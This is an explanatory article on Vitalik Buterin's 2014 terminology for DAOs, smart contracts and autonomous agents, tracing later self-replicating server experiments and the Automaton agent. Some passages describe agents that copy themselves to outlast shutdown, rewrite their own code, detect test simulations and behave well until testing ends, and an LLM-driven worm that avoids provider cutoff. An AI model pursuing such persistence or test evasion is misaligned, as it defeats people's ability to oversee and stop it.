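# Vitalik Buterin's 2014 writing on DAOs, autonomous agents and artificial intelligence

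## The ideas behind the 2014 post: Bitcoin, smart contracts and companies without managers

Vitalik Buterin is a programmer and writer who co-founded Ethereum, a platform that runs programs on a public ledger shared among many computers. On 6 May 2014, when he was twenty and Ethereum had not yet launched, he published a short post on the project's blog, *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More: An Incomplete Terminology Guide*. Several groups were then designing organizations that would run partly or wholly as software, and they used the same few words in different senses. Buterin tried to settle the terms by sorting such systems by how much they depend on people. His scale runs from smart contracts, which are simple agreements written as code, to autonomous agents, which are programs that no particular person needs to run or even know about. He considered "full artificial intelligence" the most versatile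 kind of autonomous agent, but made no argument in the post about whether such an AI would be dangerous.

People used these terms inconsistently in early 2014. At a panel in Miami that January, which the archive Early Days of Ethereum transcribed as *cointalk 015*, the moderator left the last letter of the acronym open and spoke of "DAXs", meaning "distributed autonomous" anything. One panellist, Daniel Larimer of the company Invictus Innovations, wanted people to see a blockchain as shares in a business that pays dividends. Another, Charles Hoskinson of Ethereum, talked about moving organisations such as WikiLeaks beyond the reach of any one country. Buterin was inconsistent too. In *Ethereum: Now Going Public*, his announcement that same month, he wrote that a contract on Ethereum is "like an autonomous agent", but four months later he put smart contracts and autonomous agents at opposite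 ends of his scale.

### Blockchains, mining and the 51% attack

A blockchain is a ledger with no single owner, kept by many computers that follow common rules. Bitcoin, a digital currency that appeared in 2009, was the first to gain wide use. Its ledger lists every payment. Each user signs payments with a private key, which is a secret number, and any computer on the network can check the signature by arithmetic.

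If a person signs two payments that spend the same coin, both signatures are valid, and neither shows when it was made. The network therefore needs an agreed order of events, which Bitcoin establishes by rewarding computers called miners. Miners gather recent payments into a block and compete to solve a puzzle that can be solved only by trial and error. The winner adds its block to the chain and collects new coins, which in 2013 meant 25 bitcoins roughly every ten minutes. The other miners then build on that block. A miner that builds on a different history will normally fall behind the majority, lose its blocks and earn nothing, so miners earn more by following the rules.

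This holds only while no one controls most of the computing power. In a 51% attack, a person or group with more than half of it can extend the chain faster than everyone else combined. The attacker can pay a merchant, take the goods, and then extend a rival version of the chain in which the payment never happened. Because the rival chain grows faster, the network eventually adopts it. The attacker can undo payments that looked final, but cannot forge signatures and so cannot spend other people's coins.

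### Smart contracts

Developers soon wanted blockchains to do more than record payments, and most projects added one feature at a time. Buterin thought this was like building a computer with one piece of hardware for Solitaire and another for Photoshop. Ethereum would instead offer a general programming language. Anyone could use it to write a program, store the program on the ledger and let it hold money.

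The May 2014 post defines a smart contract as a mechanism that involves digital assets and two or more parties. Some or all of the parties put assets in, and the program later divides the assets among them by a formula, using information that nobody had at the start. In Buterin's example, A wants to pay B $500 to build a website and puts the money into the contract, which locks it. When B finishes, B sends the contract a message asking for the money, and the contract pays if A agrees. B can also quit the job by sending a message that gives up the money. If B claims to have finished and A disagrees, a judge, J, decides between them after a 7-day waiting period.

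The program in this example cannot judge whether a website is good, so a person does that, and the program holds the money and carries out the verdict. Buterin had already argued for this division of labour in *DAOs Are Not Scary, Part 2* (March 2014), where he imagined a market of specialised judges, some of whom would settle certain property insurance claims from satellite images for $0.75 each.

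Buterin distinguishes smart contracts from other arrangements by their fixed number of parties, who need not all be known in advance. An open offer to swap 50 units of one asset for 10 of another is a smart contract, even though anyone may accept it. A whole exchange doesn't qualify, because the number of traders changes as people join and leave.

Hedging contracts are hard to classify under this rule. In his Miami talk, which Early Days of Ethereum transcribed under the title *vitalik buterin reveals ethereum at bitcoin miami 2014*, Buterin described one in which a saver and a speculator each put in $1,000 worth of ether, Ethereum's currency. A month later the contract looks up the price of ether, returns $1,000 worth to the saver and gives the speculator the rest. If ether has risen by 20%, the pot is worth $2,400 and the speculator gets $1,400. If it has fallen by 20%, the pot is worth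 $1,600 and the speculator gets $600. The speculator's percentage gain or loss is twice that of ether, while the saver gets back the full $1,000 unless ether loses more than half its value, which would leave less than $1,000 in the pot. If any number of speculators may join or leave, only the saver's side has a fixed membership. In May, Buterin proposed classifying such arrangements by what the fixed side wants. If it is buying a service, such as protection from price swings, the arrangement is a smart contract; if it is seeking profit, it is not. This test is workable, but it depends on people's motives, which the code does not record.

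### Companies without managers

Buterin came to the subject of automated organizations in 2013 through the decentralized autonomous corporation, or DAC, an idea from the circle around Invictus. In *Some History, Some Musings and My Take on the DAO*, Hoskinson (2016) recalled that the idea was Stan Larimer's, while Stan credited his son Daniel with the name. On 14 September 2013 Stan Larimer published *Bitcoin and the Three Laws of Robotics*, which described Bitcoin as an unmanned company, owned by the holders of its coins and staffed by its miners. Once up to speed, he wrote, such companies "no longer need (or heed) their creators". Buterin's series on the subject began five days later, and the Ethereum blog reposted it that December.

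The opening part, *Bootstrapping A Decentralized Autonomous Corporation*, asks whether a corporation, a group of people working under rules, needs the people. Buterin answered that it would need some of them for the foreseeable future, because somebody has to act in the physical world. But he noticed that two centuries of automation had worked from the bottom up, replacing factory workers but not managers. He proposed to start with management instead, by writing the company's mission into code that earns revenue, pays people for their work and finds hardware to run on, with no one in charge.

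Following Daniel Larimer, Buterin saw Bitcoin as a very early prototype of a company without managers. Its coins were 21 million shares, its miners were employees on a fixed pay scheme, and its marketing department was made up largely of shareholders promoting their own holdings. It was also extremely limited, because the only outside fact it had access to was the time, and the only thing about itself it could adjust was the difficulty of the mining puzzle.

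A more capable corporation needed a safe place to run. If it ran on a single machine, the owner could switch it off or rewrite it to send him all the money. Bitcoin avoids this by having every computer check everything, but a corporation with a wallet has a private key to hide, and if every computer can read the key, any of them can empty the wallet. Stan Larimer had concluded that a DAC could not have a wallet of its own. Giving a thousand computers a key each and requiring 501 signatures for any payment would stop a single computer from taking the money, but Buterin worked out that the signatures alone would fill about 35 kilobytes, and Bitcoin's standard software by default refused any transaction with a script above 10,000 bytes. The method also wouldn't protect secrets other than Bitcoin keys.

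His solution was secret sharing, a technique named after the cryptographer Adi Shamir. It splits a number into pieces so that any chosen quantity of them, say 501 out of 1,000, will rebuild it, while one piece fewer reveals nothing. The two-out-of-three version needs only a straight line. To hide the number 7, draw a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and give three computers the heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of these points fix the line and so recover the 7. A single point fits a line through any starting value. (Real systems use a finite set of numbers that wraps round like a clock, so that a lone piece gives no hint at all.)

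The computers can also calculate with the pieces. A second number, 5, can be hidden with the line y = 5 + 2x, whose heights are 7, 9 and 11. If each computer adds its two pieces, the results are 17, 22 and 27, which lie on a line that starts at 12. The computers have added 7 and 5 without any of them seeing either number. Multiplication takes more work, because the product of two lines is a curve, and the computers must exchange more messages to get back to a line. Addition and multiplication are enough to run any program that can be written as a fixed circuit, which is the basis of secure multiparty computation. Buterin pointed out that machine learning is also "just algebra", so the computers could jointly run the corporation's AI in the same way, with no single machine able to read or control it.

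The obstacle was the amount of computation, which grows roughly with the cube of the number of computers. Buterin calculated that 10 computers need 1,000 steps and 1,000 need a billion. A simple loop of a billion steps took about twenty seconds on his laptop, and he put the practical limit at around 1,000 computers. Turning a complicated program into a circuit adds further overhead. Because adding participants improves security but slows the computation, he reserved the method for a small "core" of the algorithm and left "more complex high-level thinking tasks" to outside contractors. In this design, people do much of the thinking while the code controls the money and the mission.

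The next part, *Bootstrapping An Autonomous Decentralized Corporation, Part 2*, discusses how such a corporation could get information about the world. Computers could vote on the facts and forfeit their pay if their answers were too far from the median. This might work for the weather in Berlin, which few people have a reason to misreport, but it fails for prices. Suppose bitcoin trades at $114, the network issues more coins when the price is high, and any report from $113 to $115 is safe from penalty. Every miner then does best to report $115, since a higher median means more new coins for miners. Once they all do so, the safe range moves up and the best report becomes $116, and so on until the currency collapses. An attacker could also take over the corporation by posing as thousands of separate computers and, with more than half the pieces of the key, empty its wallet. Buterin saw this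 as the equivalent of a 51% attack, with higher stakes. One defence was to require every participant to put up a deposit of, say, 100 bitcoins.

For other problems, such as a supplier closing down or the code needing a change, his only answer was to rely on people. *Bootstrapping a Decentralized Autonomous Corporation, Part 3* gives a similar example, a corporation that issues identity documents. It would need human agents to check faces and fingerprints, and those agents could cheat. Buterin thought a purely decentralized version was probably impossible and the best one could hope for was a hybrid with "heavy support from humans".

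At the end of Part 2, Buterin wrote that software research had so far pursued artificial intelligence, which works purely on its own, and tools, which work under human beings. The decentralized corporation would fall between the two, as software that directs people. He said it would not be an "evil heartless robot imposing an iron fist on humanity", because the tasks it had to hand out would be the ones that require the most freedom and creativity. His earlier argument gives this some support. A program that cannot measure the value of creative work cannot supervise it closely, and can only offer money and let people organize themselves. This reassurance holds only as long as the software stays that limited, and it does not settle who would answer for the corporation if it did harm.

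### "Perhaps maybe even Skynet"

By early 2014 people around Ethereum commonly called the frightening version of these ideas Skynet, after the military computer network in the *Terminator* films that sets out to exterminate humanity. Stan Larimer had already used the name for one of his imaginary companies, a harmless swarm of satellites providing an internet that nobody could bug.

Buterin used the word "Skynet" on 26 January 2014, when he presented Ethereum at the Miami conference. Hack Curio's *Decentralized Apps, Plus the Skynet Armageddon*, a later retelling, describes him saying it as he stepped away from the podium, to laughter from at least a few people, and leaves open whether he was joking. The transcript at Early Days of Ethereum confirms the words. Buterin was listing possible applications, among them crop insurance, gambling and file storage, and ended with a name registry that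 could grow into a reputation system, then "into a decentralized social network and perhaps maybe even Skynet". He did not elaborate, and the next question was about the fundraising. The remark reads as a throwaway line and is poor evidence of what he thought about AI.

At an Ethereum meetup in Manhattan in February, as *Harper's* reported in *Come With Us If You Want to Live* (2015), a young man asked how much "Skynet risk" there was. Jonathan Mohan, a volunteer for the project, predicted that automated organizations would multiply and start buying one another. He doubted that this would lead to Skynet, and suggested that perhaps the code could include the line "If Skynet then exit."

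Primavera De Filippi, a legal scholar at Harvard's Berkman Center, gave a talk on 15 April 2014 titled *Ethereum: Freenet or Skynet?* (Freenet is a network for publishing without censorship.) Her abstract describes organizations that charge users for services, pay for their own bandwidth and processing, and "no longer need (nor heed) their creators". Stan Larimer had used almost the same words as a selling point, but De Filippi saw a legal problem. She asked who is responsible for what such an organization does if nobody owns or controls it, and how a court could make it pay damages when no one can seize its assets.

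De Filippi's slides consider who might be held responsible. The creators may be anonymous and have no control, the users may have acted in good faith, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce a judgment against the organization itself. She called this "legal limbo". Her worry did not depend on the software being intelligent. Contract law protects people who signed under undue influence or without the capacity to consent, and courts apply those protections afterwards, imperfectly. A smart contract enforces its terms automatically and in advance, even if a court would not have upheld them. De Filippi used the heading "Tyranny of CODE" for this problem.

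## Software agents that need no humans, and the steps up to full AI

Buterin put smart contracts at one end of his scale, because they always involve particular people, and autonomous agents at the other. He defined an autonomous agent as a system with "no necessary specific human involvement at all". People may have to build the hardware it runs on, but nobody needs to know that the agent exists.

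The word "specific" allows an agent to depend on people in general. An agent that sells a service needs customers and companies that rent out computers, but it doesn't need any particular one of them, and none of them has to know that nobody runs the business. The definition also covers only what the agent needs, so someone may still have the power to rewrite the agent or switch it off, even if it can run without people.

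Buterin's example of an agent that already existed in 2014 was a computer virus, which copies itself between machines without anyone deliberately helping it. His post uses two scales. One measures how much a system needs people, and a virus needs nobody. The other, which Buterin called "intelligence or versatility", measures the range of situations a system can handle, and an ordinary virus handles very few. Full AI, at the far end of both scales, was his term for an agent that can "adjust to arbitrary changes in circumstances" and could in theory even manufacture its own hardware.

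A system can also be versatile without being autonomous. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that browse the web, write programs and carry out long tasks while a human sponsor supplies the accounts, computing power and money. Such an agent can do far more than a virus, but its sponsor can shut it down by revoking a password.

### The self-replicating cloud service

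Buterin imagined an automated cloud computing business as an example of what lies between a virus and full AI. It starts on one virtual private server, a share of a data-centre machine that customers rent and use like a separate computer. As its profits grow, it rents more servers, installs its software on them and adds them to its network.

Some invented figures illustrate how such a business could grow. Suppose a server costs $20 a month to rent and earns $30. After two months, the $10 monthly profit covers the first month's rent on another server. If the business starts with one server and spends its savings on new ones every two months, the fleet doubles each time and reaches 64 servers after a year. If the rent rises to $25, the profit halves and each doubling takes five months. At $30 growth stops, and above that each server loses money. The 64 servers would earn $1,920 a month only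 if there were enough customers to use them all.

None of this takes much intelligence, since a short program can pay a bill and run an installer. Intelligence matters when circumstances change, and Buterin ranked versions of the service by how much change they could handle.

The simplest version can rent only from providers that its programmers listed, such as Amazon, Microtronix and Namecheap. A better one could rent from any provider, given only a link to its website, and could find those websites with any search engine, including a new one if Google failed. At Buterin's next level, the service might upgrade its own software, perhaps with evolutionary algorithms, which make random changes to a program and keep the ones that work best. Or it might adapt to new ways of renting, such as by paying ordinary people to run its software on their desktop computers. After that it would discover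 and enter new industries, and the final step is full AI.

At each step the agent makes a choice that a programmer would otherwise have made in advance, first which companies to use and eventually what business to be in. Buterin did not explain how an agent would get from entering new industries to full AI, and gave no test for when one had.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Self-funding software was an old idea by 2014. *autonomous agents* (Back, 1998), a message to the cypherpunks mailing list, proposed a market in processing time, bandwidth and disk space where programs could pay for the resources they used. The programs might send their profits to their creators or use the money "to self propagate".

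Bitcoin gave such programs a form of money they could hold without a bank. Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent* traces the Bitcoin version of the idea to a 2011 forum post by the user julz, and says Gregory Maxwell developed it in the same discussion. In *StorJ*, Maxwell (2011) described a file-storage service that charges for every day of storage and every byte transferred. It would use its revenue to start copies of itself at other hosting companies. Each copy would set prices according to its own costs, so some would be more competitive than others.

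Maxwell's StorJ lacked the "sufficiently powerful AI" needed to find new hosts, so he proposed that it buy the knowledge from people. Someone would offer a script for installing the service at a new company and put up more than the full cost of starting the copy there. StorJ could not judge whether the script was genuine, so it would make cheating unprofitable. It would test the new copy, then send it customers and monitor its behavior. If customers complained, or the copy failed to hand over a share of its profits, the parent would shut it down and keep the money. If the copy did well, the parent would repay the investor with interest and give the copy control of itself. With this help from people, StorJ could spread to unfamiliar providers, as Buterin's second version of the cloud service does.

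Mike Hearn, a Bitcoin developer, spoke about autonomous agents at the Turing Festival in 2013. A blog post about the talk, *Mike Hearn discusses autonomous agents at Turing Festival 2013* (2014), treats "autonomous agents" as another name for decentralized autonomous organizations. In May 2014, Buterin distinguished between the two and ranked agents by versatility.

### Dangers to the agent and dangers from it

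Buterin thought autonomous agents were among the hardest things to create, because their environment is complicated, fast-changing and hostile. A dishonest hosting company might find all the servers running the service and replace them with ones that cheat. The agent would have to notice this and remove the cheating servers, or at least make them harmless.

As with Buterin's automated corporation, a host that can read the agent's private key can empty the agent's wallet. A person who loses money to a bad supplier can warn others or go to court, but Bitcoin Wiki points out that a simple program can do neither. The wiki suggests that agents pay for servers by the minute or even the second, so that a dishonest host can take only a little.

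The wiki also proposes trusted computing, which uses special hardware to prove what code a machine is running. The parent agent first copies its program, without any money, to the new server. The program then starts in a protected part of the processor, where the server's owner cannot interfere, and creates a private key there. The hardware locks the key so that only the same program can use it, and sends the parent proof of what it has done. The parent sends money only after receiving this proof. The server's owner can still switch the machine off, but would have to tamper with the chip to steal the key, which may not be worth the trouble for small sums.

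Maxwell wanted StorJ to use a simulation to test new copies that contained code from strangers, but admitted that it is very hard to stop such code from detecting the simulation and behaving well until it is over.

These are all dangers to the agent. Buterin never asked in his post whether the agent's goals suit the people around it. He came closest when he called the cloud service "more benign" than a virus. The omission is understandable in a guide to terminology, but others had already raised the question. In 1998, Back warned that an agent could cover its own costs while breaking into a series of machines and sending the stolen documents to its operator.

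Qu and colleagues warn that an agent built to earn money may find that spam or fraud pays better than honest work, even if neither its developers nor its operator intended this. They think training an AI to respect law and ethics would reduce the risk but not remove it. Greater versatility adds to the risk because it lets an agent enter new industries, including illegal ones.

### Servers that rent other servers

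Since 2016, students and researchers at Delft University of Technology have worked on the simplest version of Buterin's cloud service. In *Autonomous Self-replicating Code*, Bakker, v.d. Berg and Boodt (2016) built an agent for Tribler, an anonymous file-sharing program. The agent was meant to earn credit by carrying Tribler's traffic, sell the credit for bitcoin, use the bitcoin to order a server from one of several companies, and install itself there. The three described their final prototype as able to replicate and make money on its own, though they had decided from the start not to guarantee its security.

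Tribler's *Dollynator* documents a later version that learns which servers to buy. Each agent keeps a table of scores for the offers it knows about, raising an offer's score after a successful purchase and lowering it after a failed one. The agents share these tables. Each agent still chooses from a supplied list, and a person has to install the first copy. The project also includes a separate program for buying the agents' credit when the market has too few buyers. If the developers have to use it, they are partly subsidizing the agents.

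Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, tested a newer design, EternalSeedBox, in much more detail. Its servers distribute freely licensed videos. Every twelve hours, each server checks how many days of rent it can afford. If its lease has less than two days left, it sends its bitcoin to the richest server it can find and lets the lease run out. Otherwise, if less than 30 days are left, it extends the lease. It starts a copy only if it would have enough money left to keep running, normally for 90 days, and it gives the copy 40% of the bitcoin that remains after paying the costs.

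The researchers ran this code against simulated versions of the Bitcoin network and the hosting company. In one run, they gave the first server €10,000 and no income. The fleet grew to 33 servers within 25 simulated days, and the last one expired on day 153. This result follows from the cost of a server, about €3.27 a day. At that price, €10,000 pays for roughly 3,060 server-days, or about 93 days for each of 33 servers.

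In the other run, the servers received income and the fleet lasted 510 simulated days. Mostly between 40 and 80 servers were running, with new ones replacing those that expired. But the researchers had set the income at ten times the rent, partly because their test network lost about half of the payments. The run shows that the copying works when money is plentiful, but not that customers would pay enough. The storage also cost about ten times the commercial price.

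The servers in EternalSeedBox also evolve slightly. Each copy inherits a number called "caution", slightly altered at random, which sets how much money a server must keep before it can reproduce. While income was coming in, the less cautious servers reproduced about 50% faster. The researchers expected the cautious ones to survive better when income stopped, but they died at a slightly higher rate. The pauses were short, so the experiment provides little evidence about long shortages. It does show how a fleet can drift towards faster spending without anyone choosing that. Evolution cannot change the rest of the servers' code, so this is a very limited form of the self-improvement Buterin had in mind.

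The fleet still depends on people in two ways. It can rent servers from only one company, SporeStack, so a change to that company's ordering system could stop all reproduction. Every server also checks a public code repository once a minute and runs any new version without checking who wrote it, so anyone who controls the repository controls the whole fleet. Dogariu and Pouwelse plan to replace this update system with voting.

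### The Automaton

On 17 February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen announced the Automaton, which he called "the first AI that earns its existence". Christopher (2026), in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, notes that wallets for AI agents and a system for automatic payments already existed. Wen combined them in an agent that stops if it doesn't earn enough to keep running.

The project's documentation, Conway Research's *Automaton*, describes how the agent is meant to work. A person installs it, names it and writes its starting instruction, called a "genesis prompt". The program then creates its own Ethereum wallet. A language model repeatedly reads the agent's current situation, chooses an action and checks the result. Possible actions include running a command or registering a web address. The agent pays for its computing in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually one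 dollar. When its balance runs low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks, and it stops when the balance reaches zero.

An automaton can also edit its own code while running, and its creator has the right to inspect every change. A successful automaton can copy itself by renting another machine, putting money in a new wallet and writing a starting instruction for the copy. Unlike Buterin in 2014, Conway Research addressed the agent's goals. It gave the automaton three laws, in order of priority, that the automaton cannot edit: never harm people, even if it must stop running as a result; earn its living honestly; and do not deceive. Writing these laws down does not show that the language model will follow them.

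The documentation also does not show that any automaton supports itself. In an interview summarized in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen said that thousands of automatons were running. He also said that he was loading server credit himself, $1,000 at a time, that the agents used it up within minutes, and that he had maxed out his personal credit cards. He was vague about which agents made money, saying that an agent with a profitable method would not advertise it. That may be true, but it means outsiders cannot check his main claim. Christopher wrote that Conway's ability to deliver at scale was "yet to be verified". Buterin criticized the project two days after Wen announced it.

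The Automaton is hard to place among Buterin's versions of the cloud service. Its language model may be able to read an unfamiliar hosting company's website or try a new line of business, which would rank the agent well above the Delft systems. But according to the documentation, automatons run on a single service, Conway Cloud, and use other companies' models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Conway could close the service, and the model companies could cut off access. Buterin wrote as if an agent's intelligence would be part of its own software, but most of an automaton's intelligence comes from these rented models.

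### What still depends on people

According to Qu and colleagues, an agent can support itself only if its expected income at least covers the cost of models, other tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. The server in the earlier illustration made a profit of $10 a month. If the agent also needed $15 of language model calls each month, it would lose $5. A more versatile agent can find more ways to earn but may cost more to run.

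An agent also has to survive attempts to shut it down. Qu and colleagues argue that a group of agents can persist if it creates working copies faster than others remove them. In April 2026 they wrote that no fully self-sustaining agent yet existed. They blamed the cost, small errors that build up over long tasks, and the risk that an agent will break something when it changes itself. They still expected such agents soon, because an agent needs to be profitable at only one narrow kind of work. Most earlier agents with cryptocurrency wallets had depended on a single source of income, typically selling novelty currencies called meme coins.

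*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes another agent with the same gap. It runs on a public blockchain, and a patron had been paying its bills. A new extension charges the agent's own account for every cycle of operation and stops the agent if the balance falls too low. An agent that also earns the money it needs to keep running "is not yet realised".

By late 2026, researchers had built software that could rent servers from a fixed list and install itself on them, and Conway Research had released an agent designed to rewrite its own code. None of these projects had shown an agent finding unfamiliar providers or entering new industries while covering its costs.

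A virus avoids paying for computing by stealing it. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a prototype worm that uses a language model to adapt its attacks to the machines it encounters, and tested it on a network of computers. The worm runs the model on machines it has already taken over. Because the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it, the worm needs no account with an AI company, and no such company can cut it off. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, puts the worm's overall success rate at about 37%.

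This prototype is much more versatile than the viruses Buterin had in mind in 2014, and it could keep running without a human operator. It is not a general-purpose agent, because its makers gave it tools for one task. It still runs on computers that people built and own, and it uses a model that people trained.

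## How Buterin told a DAO from an AI

Most of the terms people disputed in 2014 described systems that fell between smart contracts and autonomous agents. Buterin distinguished these systems mainly by whether they owned valuable property and whether people or software made their decisions.

### Applications, organizations and corporations

A decentralized application, or DA, is a program that any number of people can join in any role, and it need not involve money. Buterin's examples include BitTorrent, for sharing files, and Tor, for browsing the web anonymously. Some track which participants are reliable, but nobody can sell that reputation. These programs have no internal capital, Buterin's term for valuable property that a system contains and can use to reward people. Bitcoin does have internal capital, because the network pays its miners in new coins.

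A decentralized organization, or DO, has internal capital, and people make its decisions. Buterin described any organization as property plus rules for how its members deal with one another and use that property. An ordinary company relies on managers and the courts to uphold its rules, while a DO's rules are written in code on a blockchain. A company that owns a chain of shops could become a DO by recording its shares in a blockchain contract and letting shareholders use it to vote for directors. It might still use the courts to protect its buildings, but only as a backup.

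A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, also has internal capital, but software makes its decisions. It "heavily relies on hiring individuals" for tasks that the software cannot do. In Buterin and Frank's *Decentralized Autonomous Society*, the transcript of a public conversation in December 2014, Buterin compared a DAO to a computer program that can hire and fire people.

Buterin followed Daniel Larimer in defining a decentralized autonomous corporation, or DAC, as a DAO that pays dividends to shareholders. In other DAOs, people make money by taking part, as Bitcoin's miners do. A bitcoin is not a share, because it gives its owner no claim on profits and no vote. Buterin admitted that the line between DACs and other DAOs is blurry, since anyone who owns some of a DAO's internal capital benefits when the DAO becomes popular.

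### Automation at the center, humans at the edges

Buterin put these categories into a chart with four quadrants. At the centre of a system is whatever makes the decisions, and at the edges is whatever carries them out. For systems with internal capital, the chart works out like this:

| | People at the edges | Automation at the edges |
|---|---|---|
| **Automation at the centre** | DAO | AI |
| **People at the centre** | DO or ordinary organization | Robots |

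A factory with human managers and machines on the assembly line would go in the robots' quadrant. A DAO is the reverse, with "automation at the center, humans at the edges". A second chart covered systems without internal capital, with the DA in place of the DAO. A group of people who make decisions but have no internal capital, such as the G8, is a forum.

On these definitions Bitcoin was a DAO, though it barely crossed the line from DA. Some people thought it wasn't smart enough to count, since it follows simple rules and hires nobody except miners. They wanted to reserve the term "DAO" for software with considerable intelligence of its own. Buterin replied that there had to be some difference between a DAO and an autonomous agent or AI. Arguably, he suggested, they differ in that an AI is completely autonomous, whereas a DAO can operate only with heavy involvement from people who follow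 rules that the DAO sets.

The distinction therefore depends on whether people work under the system's rules, not on its intelligence, and a DAO could be cleverer than many autonomous agents. Buterin's self-replicating cloud service rents servers from hosting companies on the companies' terms. If it started paying ordinary people to run its software at home, on terms it set, it would begin to look like a DAO. Yet Buterin listed that step as progress towards full AI.

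Near the end of the post, Buterin added that an AI should "likely exist as a network of private servers", often with proprietary code, while a DO should be open-source and run on a blockchain. He gave no reason, but it may have been expense, since the computers on a blockchain all repeat the same calculations. The remark introduces a list of open design questions, and Buterin did not discuss whether outsiders should be able to inspect an AI's code.

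### A bug or a feature

Buterin had more trouble separating a DAO from a DO. Software makes decisions using information, so whoever supplies the information can control the decisions. He imagined a group of data suppliers feeding an automated corporation false data showing that a certain account had sold it ten years of processing on a million computers. The corporation would follow its rules and send all its money to that account, but the suppliers would really have made the decision.

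His solution was to distinguish a DO from a DAO by how people regard this kind of collusion. Members can band together to steer either one, but this is a feature of a DO and a bug in a DAO. A DO is like a democracy, where the whole point is that voters combine behind what they want. Bitcoin's design, by contrast, assumes that each miner pursues its own income without caring which version of the ledger wins, so a 51% attack is an abuse. Buterin compared the distinction to that between a gang and a government that both tax shopkeepers. Both may collect the money, but the public accepts only the government's right to do so.

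Bitcoin did not always fit this description. In March 2013 a miner produced a block with more transaction inputs than any before it. Andresen (2013) explained in *March 2013 Chain Fork Post-Mortem* that version 0.8 of the Bitcoin software could handle the block but some older versions rejected it, which split the ledger into two branches. Computers running version 0.8 would accept whichever branch was longer, but those running the older versions would never accept the branch with the large block. The split could therefore end by itself only if the branch without that block became longer, and about 60% of the mining power was working on the other branch.

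Developers met in an online chat room with the operators of mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power. Bitcoin Magazine reported that major pools using version 0.8 shut down, went back to version 0.7 and restarted. The newer branch had been as many as 13 blocks ahead, but the older one overtook it after six hours. According to Princeton CITP's *Analyzing the 2013 Bitcoin fork*, the operator of a single large pool, BTC Guild, was able to decide the outcome alone. Otherwise, each miner might have waited for someone else to switch first.

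Buterin conceded that this was a deliberate 51% attack that the community saw as legitimate, which made Bitcoin a DO on that occasion. He still classified it as a DAO, with "an imperfection in its implementation of autonomy", because such events were rare. But the imperfection was useful. Without someone able to coordinate the miners, the split would probably have lasted longer, giving dishonest customers more time to spend the same coins on both branches.

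### The DAO of 2016

The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum, began selling tokens on 30 April 2016. Within a month it held more than $150 million worth of ether from over 11,000 investors, who could use their tokens to vote on which projects to fund. Despite its name, it was a decentralized organization (DO) by Buterin's 2014 definitions, because the software counted the votes and moved the money but people made the decisions.

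Emin Gün Sirer, then a computer science professor at Cornell, and two colleagues published a warning about the fund that May. Sirer (2026), in *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again*, recalls that his first concern was the fund's governance. To withdraw their money, investors had to create a "child DAO" and go through several waiting periods and votes.

The code also had a flaw, which Sirer compares to a cash machine that pays out before it updates the customer's balance. Suppose an investor is owed 10 ether. The DAO sends the 10 ether and only then sets the balance to zero. An attacker can have the money sent to a program that immediately triggers another withdrawal. The balance still shows 10, so The DAO pays again, and the program can repeat this many times. In June an attacker used this flaw to take about $60 million in ether. Sirer puts the attacker's holdings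 at 5% of all the ether in existence.

The fund's rules locked the stolen ether in a child DAO for 28 days, which gave people time to respond. On 20 July 2016, Ethereum's developers and most of its miners adopted new software that moved the money to an address where investors could reclaim it. This required changing the network's rules, which a 51% attack could not do, so everyone who used Ethereum had to decide whether to accept the change. Some refused and kept the original ledger running as Ethereum Classic.

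The theft exploited a programming mistake and did not need a majority, so it was not a collusion attack. The reversal was a coordinated effort to change the outcome, and people disagreed about whether it was legitimate. Sirer celebrated with Buterin over champagne. The blog post *Contracts, Code, and Complexity*, by someone who ran a mining node, objected that the plan made miners into a "decentralized parliament" that the writer had never agreed to join. By Buterin's test, supporters of the reversal were treating Ethereum as a DO, while opponents thought it should have behaved like a DAO.

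The test therefore mostly describes people's attitudes to a system, as Buterin acknowledged when he called it an "appeal to social consensus". Those attitudes have some basis in the design. The DAO's code included a voting procedure, for example, while Bitcoin's has none for reversing payments. But people can change their minds while the code stays the same. The test also does not measure how easily a few people could take control, which depends on how many would have to cooperate. In 2013, one pool operator was enough to decide the outcome for Bitcoin.

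### Why public code might earn trust

A business that runs on a public blockchain lets its competitors see how it works. In *Superrationality and DAOs* (January 2015), Buterin suggested why a business might still want to run on one. He warned readers that the post contained "crazy ideas" and that he did not necessarily think they were more likely right than wrong.

Buterin began with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither cheated. He took his example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Humanity needs a scarce substance to cure a fatal disease, and an AI from another universe wants the same substance to make paperclips. If both cooperate, humanity saves two billion lives and the AI gets two paperclips. If both cheat, humanity saves one billion lives and the AI gets one paperclip. If only one cheats,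 it gets three billion lives or three paperclips, and the other gets nothing. Both therefore cheat and get half of what cooperation would have given them.

Buterin argued that people often avoid this outcome because they are bad at hiding their intentions. He borrowed the economist David Friedman's point that a dishonest person has to do twice the thinking, working out both what to do and how an honest person would behave. If people can read one another, they can cooperate with honest people and refuse to with the rest. Buterin called this superrationality, and wrote that an honest agent would always do at least as well as a dishonest one.

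That holds only if agents judge one another accurately. Suppose that nearly everyone is honest, and that each agent independently judges another correctly with probability *p*. With the payoffs above, a cheat gets 1 when caught and 3 when not, an average of 3 − 2*p*. Honest agents sometimes misjudge one another too, so each averages 1 + *p*. Honest agents therefore do better than cheats only if *p* is more than two-thirds. At 90% accuracy, an honest agent averages 1.9 and a cheat 1.2.

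Buterin thought a company's intentions were harder to judge than an individual's, partly because the staff who deal with customers may not know what the rest of the company is doing. A DAO's intentions would be easier to judge, since anyone can look up the rules it uses to make decisions. Customers might trust it more as a result, which could make up for the loss of secrecy.

Buterin believed the code could push the people involved towards a particular goal, though it would not reveal what they were thinking. His example was futarchy, a system in which members choose a measure of success and use betting markets to select the policies most likely to improve it. A 2014 Ethereum Foundation blog post had suggested that futarchy might reduce irrational influences on politics, such as voters' apparent preference for taller candidates. Buterin argued that a futarchy designed to lengthen human lives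 would act very differently from one designed to make paperclips, even if the same people ran both.

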